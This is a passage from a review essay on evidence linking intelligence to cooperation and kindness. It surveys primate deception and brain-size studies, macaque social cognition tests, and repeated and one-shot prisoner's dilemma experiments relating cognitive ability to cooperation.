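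A more serious weakness is that the data consist of anecdotes. Whiten and Byrne kept every record that contributors submitted, including some they thought doubtful, and few contributors could say how often the animal did the same thing when it had nothing to gain. In one record, a gorilla built six nests in 40 minutes, each a little closer to an infant she seemed to want to reach. She may have been disguising her approach or just building nests restlessly. Whiten and Byrne proposed settling such cases by calculating how likely the behavior was to occur by chance. If a female baboon grooms a certain male under the chin in only one minute in a thousand, she is unlikely to have done so by chance just before she grabbed his meat. Observers would have to record ordinary grooming as carefully as suspicious grooming to make this calculation.

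Adjusting for effort corrects for how much people watched each species, but not for the bias of observers who expect some species to be cunning. Whiten and Byrne themselves wondered whether chimpanzees were really special or whether they attracted scientists keen to find cleverness. If primatologists expect more trickery from large-brained species, their reports could show a correlation between brain size and deception without any real difference in behaviour.

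Byrne and Whiten reasonably replied to their critics that their contributors knew the normal behaviour of their species well, and that independent observers had reported the same tricks. One commentator added that biologists' distrust of rare observations had led them to overlook infanticide among primates for years. Still, Whiten and Byrne agreed that anecdotes were only a starting point for more systematic work. The correlation with the neocortex is therefore suggestive, but it needs support from data collected with a baseline in mind.

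### Whether cooperative species deceive more

Whiten and Byrne had received no reports of deception in gibbons or in marmosets and tamarins. They suggested that deception may seldom benefit these animals because they live in small family groups that depend on cooperation. McNally and Jackson, by contrast, expected species that cooperate in more ways to deceive more, because in their model cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit.

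They tested this prediction with Byrne and Whiten's catalogue and later published cases. Their 24 species were three prosimians, seven New World monkeys, ten Old World monkeys and four apes. Each species scored one point for each of three cooperative behaviours that researchers had seen in it: forming coalitions, sharing food, and caring for others' young. McNally and Jackson controlled for relative neocortex size and for research effort, which they measured by the number of papers about each species between 1982 and 2012. They also controlled for kinship between species, since close relatives may behave alike simply because they inherited the behaviour from the same ancestor.

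More cooperative species deceived more. In free-ranging animals, each extra point of cooperativeness raised the logarithm of the deception rate plus one by 0.96, with a standard error of 0.34 (*p* = 0.010). If the logarithms are natural, each additional cooperative behaviour multiplied the deception rate plus one by about 2.6, although the data are compatible with anything from 1.3 to 5.3. Including captive animals reduced the effect to 0.72 (*p* = 0.005).

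Neocortex size no longer had a significant effect in this analysis, which seems to contradict Byrne and Corp. But in the free-ranging sample, the estimated effect was positive and very uncertain (0.83, with a standard error of 0.63), so it could have been large or absent. With captive animals included, the estimate was close to zero. One possible explanation is that species with a large neocortex also tend to cooperate in more ways, in which case 24 species are too few to separate the two effects.

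McNally and Jackson relied on the same anecdotes as Byrne and Corp and called their result initial support for their hypothesis. Their measure of cooperation was crude. A species that shares food daily scored the same as one that shares it occasionally, and coalitions counted as cooperation even though monkeys often form them to attack another monkey. Even so, the result counts against the idea that species are either cooperative or deceitful. Chimpanzees that help one another in fights, for example, may also have more opportunities to let one another down.

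### The dispute over diet and social life

Brain size is easier to measure than deception, so researchers have argued more about why some primates have larger brains than others. For years the main evidence for Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis was that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien and colleagues (2017) challenged the hypothesis with a sample of more than 140 species, newer evolutionary trees and updated statistics. After controlling for body size and how closely the species were related, they found that diet predicted brain size, with fruit-eaters having larger brains than leaf-eaters, but that several measures of social life did not.

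A fruit diet could favor a larger brain because the animal has to remember where trees are, and because some foods require skill to extract. Fruit also provides more accessible energy than leaves, so it may support a larger brain without being the reason a larger brain was useful.

Powell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year, although their results changed with the dataset they used. According to *Why big brains?* (2021), both teams found stronger and more consistent links with ecology than with social life. *Why big brains?* itself found that diet appeared in all the best models of primate brain size, and that two measures of sociality were also linked to the size of the whole brain. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, also found that both played a role.

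Body size is part of the reason results in this field are inconsistent. *Whatever you want* (2019), a paper on the problem, points out that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size between primates. Researchers who control for it are therefore trying to explain the remaining 10% or less, and small changes in the data or method can alter the answer.

Researchers also disagree about which measure of the brain to use. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses. Social life and cooperative behaviour tended to correlate with the absolute size of the brain or neocortex, while diet tended to correlate with brain size relative to body size. A gorilla, for instance, has a large brain, but not an especially large one for its body. One team could therefore link brain size to social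 life and another could link it to diet, and both could be right about the measure they used. The correlations with diet and group size cannot show which measure is a better guide to intelligence.

Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, in *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024), tried to be more precise by examining parts of the brain with known functions. They measured two regions in 31 brains from 16 species. The first, the frontal pole, helps people and macaques assess their own thinking and may help them understand others. The second, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, supports working memory. The researchers used the distance a species travels each day to indicate how hard its food is to find, and population density to indicate how demanding its social life is.

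Body mass, travel distance and population density together best explained the size of the frontal pole and of the whole brain. On a standardised scale, travel distance had a slightly larger effect than density on whole-brain size (0.42 against 0.35), while their effects on the frontal pole were about equal (0.36 and 0.38). Density had a much smaller effect on the dorsolateral region. This pattern makes sense if animals need working memory mainly to find food, but need to reflect on their thoughts both to find food and to deal with companions.

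However, the evidence that the frontal pole has a special social role is thin. The sizes of the two regions and the whole brain were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), and the effects of travel and population density on the frontal pole disappeared once Bouret and colleagues controlled for whole-brain size. The link between density and whole-brain size also lost statistical significance in four of the 16 analyses that each left out one species. Population density is an indirect measure of social life, because animals can live close together without having complicated relationships.

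Dunbar (2026) has since defended the social explanation in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. He returned to a 1999 analysis in which Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn compared pairs of living species and found no relation between group size and relative brain size. Using the same brain measurements but newer data on group size, Dunbar found a correlation of 0.61 (*p* = 0.005) between the paired species' difference in relative brain size and their difference in group size.

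Dunbar accepts that fruit-eating species tend to have larger brains, but he argues that group living drove the increase. In his account, primates that moved into habitats with more predators protected themselves by living in larger groups. Holding these groups together required larger brains, and a richer diet supplied the energy for them. He also argues that the studies that found no link between brain size and group size had tested what constrains brain growth, not what selects for it. If so, the social brain hypothesis also predicts a strong correlation between brain size and diet.

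This account is plausible, but Dunbar's data give it only moderate support. The brain dataset yields only 31 pairs of species. He infers the order of events from a path analysis, which uses correlations between living animals to compare chains of cause and effect. The best chain ran from group size to brain size to body size (*p* = 0.028), but an unmeasured influence on all three could produce a similar pattern. Dunbar also sorted the pairs into clusters by their distance from a trend line and found very tight trends within each cluster. Sorting data this way tends to make trends look tight, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. The correlation with group size across all the pairs does not depend on the clusters.

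These studies make it likely that food and social life both influenced primate brains. Even conclusive evidence for the social brain hypothesis would not show whether clever primates are manipulative or kind. If finding fruit was the main evolutionary pressure, manipulation and cooperation would both have contributed less to primate intelligence.

### Large brains in solitary animals

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish provide a useful test of whether social life explains large brains. They have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates relative to body size, yet most live largely alone. Many die after breeding once, so they have little chance to raise or teach their young, and some eat their own kind. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species and found that those living in shallower water or on the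 seafloor had larger brains, while measures of sociality were unrelated to brain size.

Basava and colleagues had predicted this result from a mathematical model in which a larger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge. An animal can acquire that knowledge from others or through trial and error. Where food is plentiful but hard to obtain, individual learning can provide enough extra calories to support a larger brain. For example, an octopus that learns to open a new kind of shell can benefit even if it never meets another octopus.

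The study shows that a complex social life is not necessary for a large brain. It does not prove that rich habitats caused cephalopod brains to grow, and Basava and colleagues do not claim that it does. Social life may still be important in other animals. Basava and colleagues cite a review that found an overall positive relationship between sociality and cognition, although most of the research concerned mammals and birds. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) reports the same pattern within species of wild fish. Among African mole-rats and among reptiles, however, solitary animals have larger brains than social ones. Intelligence can apparently evolve in several ways, including in animals that have little use for charming or deceiving others.

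### Gentle and harsh macaques

Brain size and group size are poor guides to how animals treat one another, but two species of macaque allow a more direct comparison. Rhesus and Barbary macaques are closely related, have similar brains and bodies, and live in groups of similar size and structure. Rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and intense aggression, and subordinates give formal signals of submission. Barbary macaques are more tolerant, with flatter hierarchies, more friendly contact and more coalitions. Barbary macaques should be better at understanding others if that ability goes with gentleness, while rhesus macaques should be better at it if it serves mainly to outwit rivals.

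Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tested 40 Barbary macaques in an English wildlife park and 60 rhesus macaques on an island off Puerto Rico. All were males living in groups they had formed themselves. Each monkey faced a human experimenter in three social tasks:

- **Gaze-following:** The experimenter looked up or down, and a monkey that followed her gaze would look up more often when she did.
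- **Knowledge:** The experimenter watched a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes, then reached into that box or the empty one. A monkey that kept track of what she knew should stare longer when she reached into the empty box.
- **Goals:** The experimenter reached for one of two objects. After the objects had swapped places, she reached for the same object or the other one. A monkey that understood what she wanted should stare longer when she changed her target.

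In a fourth test, the experimenter tested the monkey's boldness by putting down a food box with an unfamiliar toy behind it. Schwob and colleagues counted a monkey as passing a social task if its responses tended in the expected direction.

| | Barbary macaques | Rhesus macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Passed gaze-following | 50% | 40% |
| Passed knowledge | 77% | 63% |
| Passed goals | 66% | 59% |
| Passed all three | 35% | 12% |
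| Approached the unfamiliar toy | 7.5% | 41% |

Rhesus macaques were much bolder, but the species did not differ significantly in how they distinguished the two kinds of trial in any social task. Boldness did not predict an individual's social performance. The evidence was strongest for gaze-following. Pooled across species, the monkeys looked up in 37.5% of trials in which the experimenter looked up and 14% of trials in which she looked down. In the knowledge task, they looked at the surprising reach for 4.0 seconds and the expected one for 2.9 seconds. The evidence was weakest for goals, where an effect appeared only when Schwob and colleagues analysed both species together.

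A larger share of Barbary macaques than rhesus macaques passed all three tasks (*p* = 0.006), which suggests a possible advantage for the gentler species. Some of this gap comes from small differences on each task adding up. Based on the pass rates in the table, about 25% of Barbary macaques and 15% of rhesus macaques would pass all three if passing one task had no bearing on passing another. Scores on the three tasks were almost uncorrelated, and a monkey could pass a task by chance, so passing all three is not a reliable sign of a general social talent. A combined score based on the size of each monkey's responses showed no difference between the species.

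This comparison helps test whether social skill and gentleness go together, because the species differ in how harshly their members treat one another but are similar in many other ways. The results suggest that a species can be good at reading others whether its members are tolerant or domineering. A rhesus macaque might use this skill to see which food a rival has noticed, and a Barbary macaque might use it to see who wants grooming.

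However, two species provide only one comparison, and the two populations live in different places. Schwob and colleagues tested no females, and the monkeys were responding to a human. Tolerance also differs from benevolence, since a Barbary macaque that lets a neighbour feed nearby may have little reason to fight.

### From species to individuals

Comparisons between species can show which abilities tend to accompany which ways of life. They are less useful for finding causes because virtually all the evidence is correlational, as Dunbar and Shultz (2017) acknowledge in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*

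Comparisons across species also cannot establish whether a cleverer individual cares more about others, because a pattern between species may be absent or reversed within each one. Suppose that monkeys of one species share food ten times a month on average and deceive each other once, while monkeys of another share twenty times and deceive each other four times. The species that shares more also deceives more, but within that species, the monkeys that deceive most may share least.

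Research on the evolution of social intelligence has a similar gap. *Linking social attention to reproductive state and future reproduction in female monkeys* (Hernández-Pacheco, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that most tests of the theory compare brain sizes or the average skills of groups. Few researchers have examined its prediction that individuals with better social skills will leave more offspring than others in their own population. To find out whether cleverer individuals are kinder, researchers have to measure both the abilities and conduct of many members of one species, as they have done with humans.

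## Experiments with repeated dilemmas

Economists and psychologists have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how cognitive ability relates to cooperation. Participants take a reasoning test and play the game for money, usually with anonymous partners. Early researchers looked for correlations between test scores and cooperation. Later ones grouped players by ability and observed how each group behaved over dozens of games.

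### Early correlations

One of the clearest early results comes from a 1999 experiment by Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger, in which twins played 100 rounds against each other, knowing who their partner was. The higher a pair's average IQ, the more often both twins cooperated (*r* = 0.31) and the less often both defected (*r* = −0.27). With a correlation of 0.31, a pair in the upper half for IQ has about a 60% chance of being in the upper half for mutual cooperation. But twins share a past and a future outside the laboratory, so the result may not hold for strangers. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) report in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner’s dilemma* that the correlation was only 0.1, and not statistically significant, in a 150-round experiment that Terhune published in 1974.

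In 2008, Garett Jones found a similar pattern across universities. He compared 36 studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every extra 100 points on their university's average SAT score.

Ability may not explain this pattern, because universities with higher average scores differ in many other ways. Their students may come from richer families, or be more likely to live on campus and expect to meet their partners again. Experimenters at different universities also used different payoffs, instructions and numbers of rounds. Jones used each university's average score, not the scores of the people who played, so the pattern could appear even if the cleverest students at each university cooperated no more than their classmates.

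Al-Ubaydli and colleagues had 167 students at George Mason University play ten rounds with one anonymous partner and later take Raven's test. If both members of a pair scored one standard deviation higher, the chance that both cooperated in a given round was about 10 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 22%. But a player's own score did not significantly predict how often that player cooperated. The estimated increase was 2.6 points per standard deviation, with a plausible range from a small decrease to an increase of about 7 points.

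These results fit together if ability matters mainly once cooperation has begun. Higher scorers were no more likely than others to cooperate in the first round. But when both players had cooperated in that round, higher scorers were more likely to cooperate again in the second. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 51 such choices. The estimate was 26 percentage points per standard deviation in one analysis and 11 in another with more controls.

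Many players, whatever their ability, seem to have cooperated for strategic reasons. Cooperation averaged 40% in rounds two to nine and fell to 23% in the tenth, when everyone knew the game was about to end.

### Groups sorted by ability

The experiments that Proto and colleagues published in 2019 give stronger evidence, because they compare students at the same university who played under the same rules. In total, 792 people took part at the University of Warwick, and almost none had studied economics or game theory. Some sessions grouped people by ability, some by personality, and some mixed them.

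In the sessions grouped by ability, participants took Raven's test on the first day. Two days later they returned to play with others who had scored in the same half of the distribution. The experimenters did not explain how they had formed the groups. Of the roughly 100 participants they asked afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

Sessions usually lasted 45 minutes. Each player played a repeated game, or match, with one partner until it ended by chance, then started another match with someone else. The payoffs were those given earlier: each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12.

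With a continuation probability of 0.75, the higher- and lower-scoring groups behaved alike in their first five matches. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring groups. The higher scorers were no more cooperative at the start, so the difference therefore came from how players used their experience.

Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to rounds that followed mutual cooperation, in which lower scorers defected more often. After a partner defected, players in both groups usually defected too, and higher scorers were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so.

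The lower scorers' behaviour also lost them money. In the last five matches, about 44% of them seemed to be following a strategy of always defecting, compared with fewer than 5% in the higher-scoring groups. A player in the lower-scoring group could have earned 28% more by cooperating conditionally. Some of these losses may reflect bad luck more than bad reasoning, because each player saw only her own matches, and someone who had met several defectors could reasonably have concluded that cooperation did not pay.

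The mixed sessions allowed Proto and colleagues to check whether clever players exploit others. Cooperation rose among both higher and lower scorers, and their earnings converged towards the end, so the higher scorers did not seem to be exploiting their partners. However, defecting against a cooperator earns a player only 2 units more than cooperating, while it reduces the partner's earnings by 36. A clever egoist therefore has little reason to defect in this game, and might behave differently if the gain were larger.

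### Why the length of the game matters

Proto and colleagues tested whether more intelligent people simply prefer to cooperate, in which case they should do so in shorter games too. They lowered the continuation probability to 0.5, which cut the average match from four rounds to two. Cooperation was then low in both groups, and the gap largely disappeared.

Cooperation increased in one of the four higher-scoring sessions, but Proto and colleagues treated this session as an anomaly. The claim that the groups behaved alike depends partly on that decision. Even so, the other three sessions show that higher scorers did not cooperate unconditionally.

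The payoffs help explain why. Suppose half the players in a session always defect and the other half play grim trigger, which means they cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for the rest of the match. The table gives a player's expected total payoff from a match.

| | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection | Average for an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuation probability 0.75** | | | |
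| Play grim trigger | 192 | 87 | 139.5 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 | 112.5 |
| **Continuation probability 0.5** | | | |
| Play grim trigger | 96 | 37 | 66.5 |
| Always defect | 75 | 50 | 62.5 |

Grim trigger earns 24% more than constant defection in the longer game but only 6% more in the shorter game, where the advantage disappears if cooperators are scarce. Proto and colleagues estimated that 77% of lower scorers always defected by the end of the shorter games. If the remaining 23% played grim trigger, a newcomer would earn about 56 units by always defecting and 51 by also playing grim trigger. The lower scorers who defected in the shorter game were therefore mostly making the more profitable choice.

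The shorter game also offers a test of concern for the partner. A selfish player should cooperate if her chance of meeting a cooperative partner is above about 16% in the longer game or 38% in the shorter one. If she values each unit her partner receives at a quarter of a unit for herself, her threshold in the shorter game falls to 16%, so she should find cooperation as attractive there as a selfish player does in the longer game. If higher scorers had cared this much more about their partners than lower scorers did, they should have cooperated noticeably more in the shorter game as well. In three of the four sessions, there was no sign that they did.

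### How ability reduces errors

Proto and colleagues attribute the gap in the longer game mainly to errors in carrying out a plan. They draw on research by psychologist John Duncan and colleagues into goal neglect, the failure to apply a rule that a person knows and can state. In one of Duncan's tasks, people see pairs of letters and numbers and read out any letter on the right. Occasionally they see a plus sign, which means they should carry on, or a minus sign, which means they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores ignore the sign more often.

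In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule might be to keep cooperating as long as the partner does. A player who forgets the rule may notice only that defecting earns 50 units this round and cooperating earns 48. If her partner plays grim trigger, defecting gains her 2 units now but reduces her earnings from 48 to 25 in every later round, an expected loss of 69 units at a continuation probability of 0.75.

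The model expresses the chance of choosing the worse of two actions as

Pr(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(*λ* × gap)).

The gap is the difference in value between the better action and the worse one, including what the player expects from later rounds. The number *λ* (lambda) measures how precisely she responds to that difference. When *λ* is zero, she chooses between the two actions at random. As *λ* grows, her chance of error shrinks towards zero. In the model, ability raises *λ* but leaves the values of the actions unchanged, so more able players want the same outcomes as everyone else but more consistently choose the actions that lead to them.

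Small differences in error rates can have large effects because cooperation requires both players to avoid errors in every round. A four-round match involves eight choices, so if both players intend to cooperate throughout, the chance that neither makes an error is (1 − error rate)⁸. The table shows the results when the gap is 1.

| *λ* | Chance of error in one choice | Chance of four rounds without an error |
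|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 36% |
| 3 | 5% | 68% |
| 4 | 2% | 86% |

Two players who each err 12% of the time will probably stop cooperating before the match ends, while two who each err 5% of the time probably will not. This can also reduce cooperation in later matches, because a player whose partner suddenly defects may trust the next one less.

Proto and colleagues tested this explanation with other games. In a repeated stag hunt, two players earned 48 units each by hunting a stag together. A player who hunted hares earned 25 whatever the other did, and one who hunted the stag alone earned nothing. Once both were hunting the stag, neither could gain, even briefly, by switching to hares. Both ability groups soon learned to hunt together and continued to do so. In another game, players could earn 48 units each by compromising, but either could get 52 by insisting on her preferred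 option while her partner gave way. The higher scorers kept to the compromise more often. Ability therefore seems to help people resist a small immediate gain that would undermine a profitable arrangement.

The formula implies that the effect of ability depends on the size of the gap, but the estimates from Proto and colleagues' four games did not follow that pattern. Fitting those estimates required a more general version in which the effect also depends on whether the game sets a short-term gain against a long-term loss.

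Proto and colleagues interpreted every defection after mutual cooperation as an error, because it would reduce the player's earnings under any of the strategies they had identified. A player who deliberately betrayed her partner for 2 extra units would look the same in their data as one who lost concentration.

In the formula, the error rate depends only on *λ* multiplied by the gap, so higher scorers could make fewer errors either because they are more precise or because they care about their partners, which would widen the gap by making cooperation more valuable to them. But care would have to be implausibly strong to have a large effect. Against grim trigger in the longer game, a selfish player faces a gap of 192 − 125 = 67 units. If she values each unit her partner receives at *w* units for herself, the gap becomes 67 + 105*w*. To reduce her errors from 27% to 5%, the gap would have to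 triple, which requires *w* to be about 1.3, meaning that she values her partner's money more than her own.

### Mixed groups and harsher strategies

People seldom deal only with others of similar ability, so Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups sorted by ability with mixed groups. In Heidelberg, they placed 108 people in sorted sessions and 106 in mixed ones, and used the same payoffs with a continuation probability of 0.75. As before, ability did not predict whether players cooperated in the first round.

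Lower scorers did much better in mixed groups. In the first 20 matches, the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less often than the mixed groups and earned 5.6 fewer units on average. The higher-scoring groups cooperated about 10% more often than the mixed groups and earned 2.5 more units. After that, the difference between the higher-scoring and mixed groups was no longer significant, but the lower-scoring groups remained behind. Across all participants, mixing higher and lower scorers increased both cooperation and earnings.

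Part of the reason is that players learned from their partners. They were more likely to open with cooperation if more of their previous partners had done so, and lower scorers met such partners more often in mixed groups. The higher scorers had not chosen this arrangement and did not know whom they were playing with, so this benefit does not show that they were generous.

Higher scorers were harsher in mixed groups than in sorted groups, and were less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected against them. Proto and colleagues rank four common strategies from harshest to mildest as always defect, grim trigger, tit-for-tat (which can return to cooperation after retaliating) and always cooperate.

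They argue that harsher strategies do relatively better when players make more errors. In a simplified version of their argument, using the payoffs of the longer game, a grim-trigger player who means to cooperate defects by accident 10% of the time, and after any defection both players defect until the match ends. Two grim-trigger players can then expect about 150 units each instead of 192. Constant defectors lose much less from these accidents because they get little cooperation even without them. A selfish player should now choose grim trigger only if she thinks her chance of meeting another grim-trigger player is above about 30%, compared with 16% without errors. With accidents 20% of the time, the threshold rises to about 46%.

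Errors also affect the choice between the two retaliating strategies. When errors are rare, tit-for-tat has an advantage over grim trigger because players can recover from an accident. As errors become more common, this advantage shrinks, and when they are common enough, only constant defection survives. Error rates in the experiment averaged between 2 and 10% but were higher in the early matches. A group that begins with many errors may therefore drift towards defection and stay there even after its members become more careful.

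Proto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In a transition error, the player loses track of where she is in her plan, for example by not noticing that her partner's last move calls for retaliation. In an action error, she knows what the plan requires but chooses the other action, perhaps because she is distracted. Players with higher scores made fewer errors of both kinds, though the evidence was stronger for transition errors.

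*Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) describes a close replication of this work. The new experiments had a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. They confirmed that intelligence does not predict cooperation in the first period, that more intelligent players are more likely to cooperate conditionally, and that they make fewer errors in carrying out their strategies. The main pattern is therefore unlikely to have arisen by chance, but both teams used the same kind of game, so the replication cannot show whether the pattern holds in other settings.

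### When players learn their partner's score

In ordinary life, people often have some idea of each other's intelligence. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021) examined how this knowledge affects cooperation. In their experiment, 100 people took Raven's test and then played 26 matches of the prisoner's dilemma. In some sessions, players saw their own score and their partner's approximate score. In the others, they saw neither.

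Showing players the scores reduced cooperation. By the tenth match, players who could see the scores were about 15 percentage points less likely to open with cooperation than players who could not. The effect was stronger when the two scores were far apart, and it came mainly from the higher-scoring partner. Seeing that a partner had scored lower cut a player's odds of opening with cooperation by more than 75%. A 75% reduction in the odds would turn an 80% chance of cooperating into a 50% chance.

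Cooperation mostly recovered in the second half of the sessions, as higher scorers apparently learned that defecting did not benefit them. Until then, lower scorers more often received the worst payoff, 12 units, because they had cooperated with a partner who defected.

In the 2021 version, Lambrecht and colleagues wrote that higher scorers were trying to earn more by not cooperating. In the abstract of the published version (2024), they write that higher scorers trusted less able partners less. Distrust is the more plausible motive for players who understood the payoffs, because a player who defects gains only 2 units if her partner cooperates but avoids a loss of 13 if her partner defects. A higher scorer may have thought that a less able partner would not see the benefits of cooperation, or would make mistakes.

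Either interpretation counts against the idea that clever people are especially considerate towards the less able. When players could see that their scores were far apart, they were somewhat more lenient after one of them had broken off mutual cooperation. But this leniency came later in the match, and the higher scorers had often defected in the first round.

Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game with a larger reward for selfishness. Two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, and each preferred a different one. The favoured player received 48 units and the other 25, but both received nothing if they failed to agree. When scores were visible, higher scorers tried to force their preferred outcome on their partners, and the odds of agreement fell by almost 20%. When the less favoured player received only 12 units instead of 25, the pattern reversed, and pairs settled more often on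 the outcome that the lower scorer preferred.

Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that this second result arose because the difference in scores helped the players decide who should give way when agreement was hard to reach. The result may not reflect kindness, since a selfish player facing a stubborn partner would also give way, earning 12 units instead of the nothing that comes from a stalemate. Together, the results of the two games suggest that higher scorers adjust to the situation in ways that can either hurt or help their partners.

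### Rationality and intelligence

If higher scorers cooperate more because they follow their plans more consistently, people who are consistent in other kinds of decisions should also cooperate more. In *Rationality and Cooperation* (2026), Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos tested this prediction with 256 participants in Nottingham.

They measured rationality with 25 choices that had nothing to do with other people. In each, participants divided points between two accounts, and the computer later picked one account to pay out, with equal odds. Points were often cheaper in one account than in the other, so someone who bought more points in the expensive account was wasting money. The researchers combined the choices into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the choices were perfectly consistent with pursuing a single sensible goal. These scores were only mildly correlated with scores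 on a short version of Raven's test.

Participants then played 30 matches of the same prisoner's dilemma, with a 75% chance after each round that the match would continue. Each person played only with others in the same quarter of the rationality scores. In the first round, the most rational quarter cooperated no more than the rest. By the later matches, they cooperated about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for the other three quarters combined.

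Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues estimated how often players made each kind of error:

| | First half of session | Second half of session |
|---|---|---|
| **Action errors** | | |
| Most rational quarter | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Other three quarters | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| **Transition errors** | | |
| Most rational quarter | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Other three quarters | 3.9% | 3.8% |

They conclude that rationality supports cooperation by helping people do what their plan requires, which prevents action errors, while intelligence supports it by helping them keep track of the plan, which prevents transition errors.

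The evidence for such a neat division is limited. The most rational quarter also made significantly fewer transition errors, although the difference was smaller in absolute terms. The claim about intelligence relies heavily on the 2022 experiment, in which higher scorers made fewer errors of both kinds. The groups also had different experiences, and it may be easier to follow a cooperative plan when everyone else in the group is cooperating. Some of the difference in errors could therefore be a result of cooperation as well as a cause of it.

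People who had divided points consistently between two accounts of their own became more cooperative partners, even though that task involved no concern for anyone else. Groups sorted by a skill with no obvious connection to kindness can therefore differ in cooperation by about 30 percentage points.

### Evidence about motives

Proto and colleagues asked participants in the 2019 experiments why they had cooperated. The higher and lower scorers did not differ significantly in how far they agreed that cooperating was the right thing to do (*p* = 0.74) or that it made them feel nice (*p* = 0.24). People may not know or admit their real motives, and a non-significant difference does not prove that the groups were the same. But if higher scorers had cooperated twice as often because they were kinder, their answers would probably have differed at least slightly from those of lower scorers.

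The timing of cooperation also suggests that concern for others does not explain why high-ability groups cooperated more. Such concern should affect how people treat a new partner before they have learned anything about the game. Groups high in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, did cooperate more from the start, though their lead then shrank. High-ability groups had no lead at the start and gained one with experience.

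Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, analysed an experiment in which 394 students at Purdue University chose one of ten complete strategies, such as grim trigger or always defect, at the start of each match. The computer then played the strategy for them, so lapses in concentration could not cause errors in carrying it out. Under these conditions, cognitive ability did not predict cooperation.

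This is what the error explanation predicts. If more able people cared more about their partners, they should have picked more cooperative strategies, and they did not. However, unlike the earlier experimenters, Gill and Rosokha did not sort players into groups by ability, so lower scorers could not get stuck in a group where almost everyone defected. Their players also chose a plan in advance, which may feel different from responding to a partner round by round, although earlier researchers found that people use similar strategies either way.

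Ability did affect how the students reasoned about one another. Gill and Rosokha asked them which strategies they expected others to choose, and used the answers to sort some of the students into levels. A level-1 player assumes that others choose at random and picks the best response to that. A level-2 player assumes that others are level-1 players and picks the best response to them. More able students were more likely to reason at level 2 than at level 1, and their predictions were modestly more accurate by the end. People can use the skill of anticipating others to cooperate or to cheat, and in this experiment it did not lead to more or less cooperation.

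Another way to isolate motives is to replace the partner with a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots that they knew were following grim trigger. Nobody benefits from a player's kindness to a robot, so cooperation can reflect only the player's own interests, habits or mistakes. If ability improved cooperation with robots as much as with people, concern for the partner would not be needed to explain the effect. The evidence on this is weak. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite one experiment in which IQ correlated positively but not significantly with cooperation with a computer, and the participants had no financial reason to play well.

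The repeated experiments are good evidence that ability helps people sustain an arrangement that benefits them, especially when they could make a small immediate gain by breaking it. Their partners benefit too, and a group of people with this skill can be much better off than a group without it. But none of the experiments gives any sign that higher scorers care more about their partners. The experiments cannot rule this out completely, because when cooperating is in a player's own interest, a kind player and a selfish one who understands the game will often make the same choices. Their motives are easier to tell apart when being generous means giving something up and getting nothing back.

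## Experiments with one-shot games and giving

One-shot anonymous games are a better test of concern for others than repeated games, because cooperating cannot bring a later reward. A person who gives up money anyway may care about the other player. She may also be following a habit that serves her well in ordinary life, where people usually meet again, or she may have misunderstood the rules.

Cognitive ability could affect each of these. People with higher ability are probably better at understanding the rules and noticing when a habit does not suit the situation. They might therefore keep more money than others even if they care about people just as much. This may partly explain why researchers have found negative, positive and null relationships between ability and generosity in these games.

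### Cooperation between strangers

In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), Kanazawa and Fontaine had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play a single round of the game from separate rooms. Players earned 3 units each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Afterwards they took a 33-question test similar to Raven's. Of those who scored at or below the median, 53% had cooperated, compared with 37% of those above it. After adjusting for sex and experimental condition, Kanazawa and Fontaine estimated that the odds of cooperating fell by almost half with 15 extra IQ points.

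This is weak evidence because the sample was small. Without the adjustments, a gap of 16 percentage points between groups of 38 and 30 people could easily arise by chance (*p* is about 0.19). The adjusted estimate is compatible with a fall in the odds of between 4% and 72%. The relationship came entirely from the lower-scoring half. Among the higher scorers, cooperation rose slightly with IQ, but not significantly.

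In their evolutionary explanation, Kanazawa and Fontaine argue that the human brain struggles with situations that did not exist in the ancestral environment, such as anonymous exchange, and that general intelligence evolved to handle new problems. More intelligent players should therefore find it easier to grasp that nobody will ever learn what they did. To test this, they had some participants decide in front of a video of a man who seemed to be playing the same game. The video appeared to raise cooperation from 35% to 56%. If the theory is right, it should influence less intelligent players more. The difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant.

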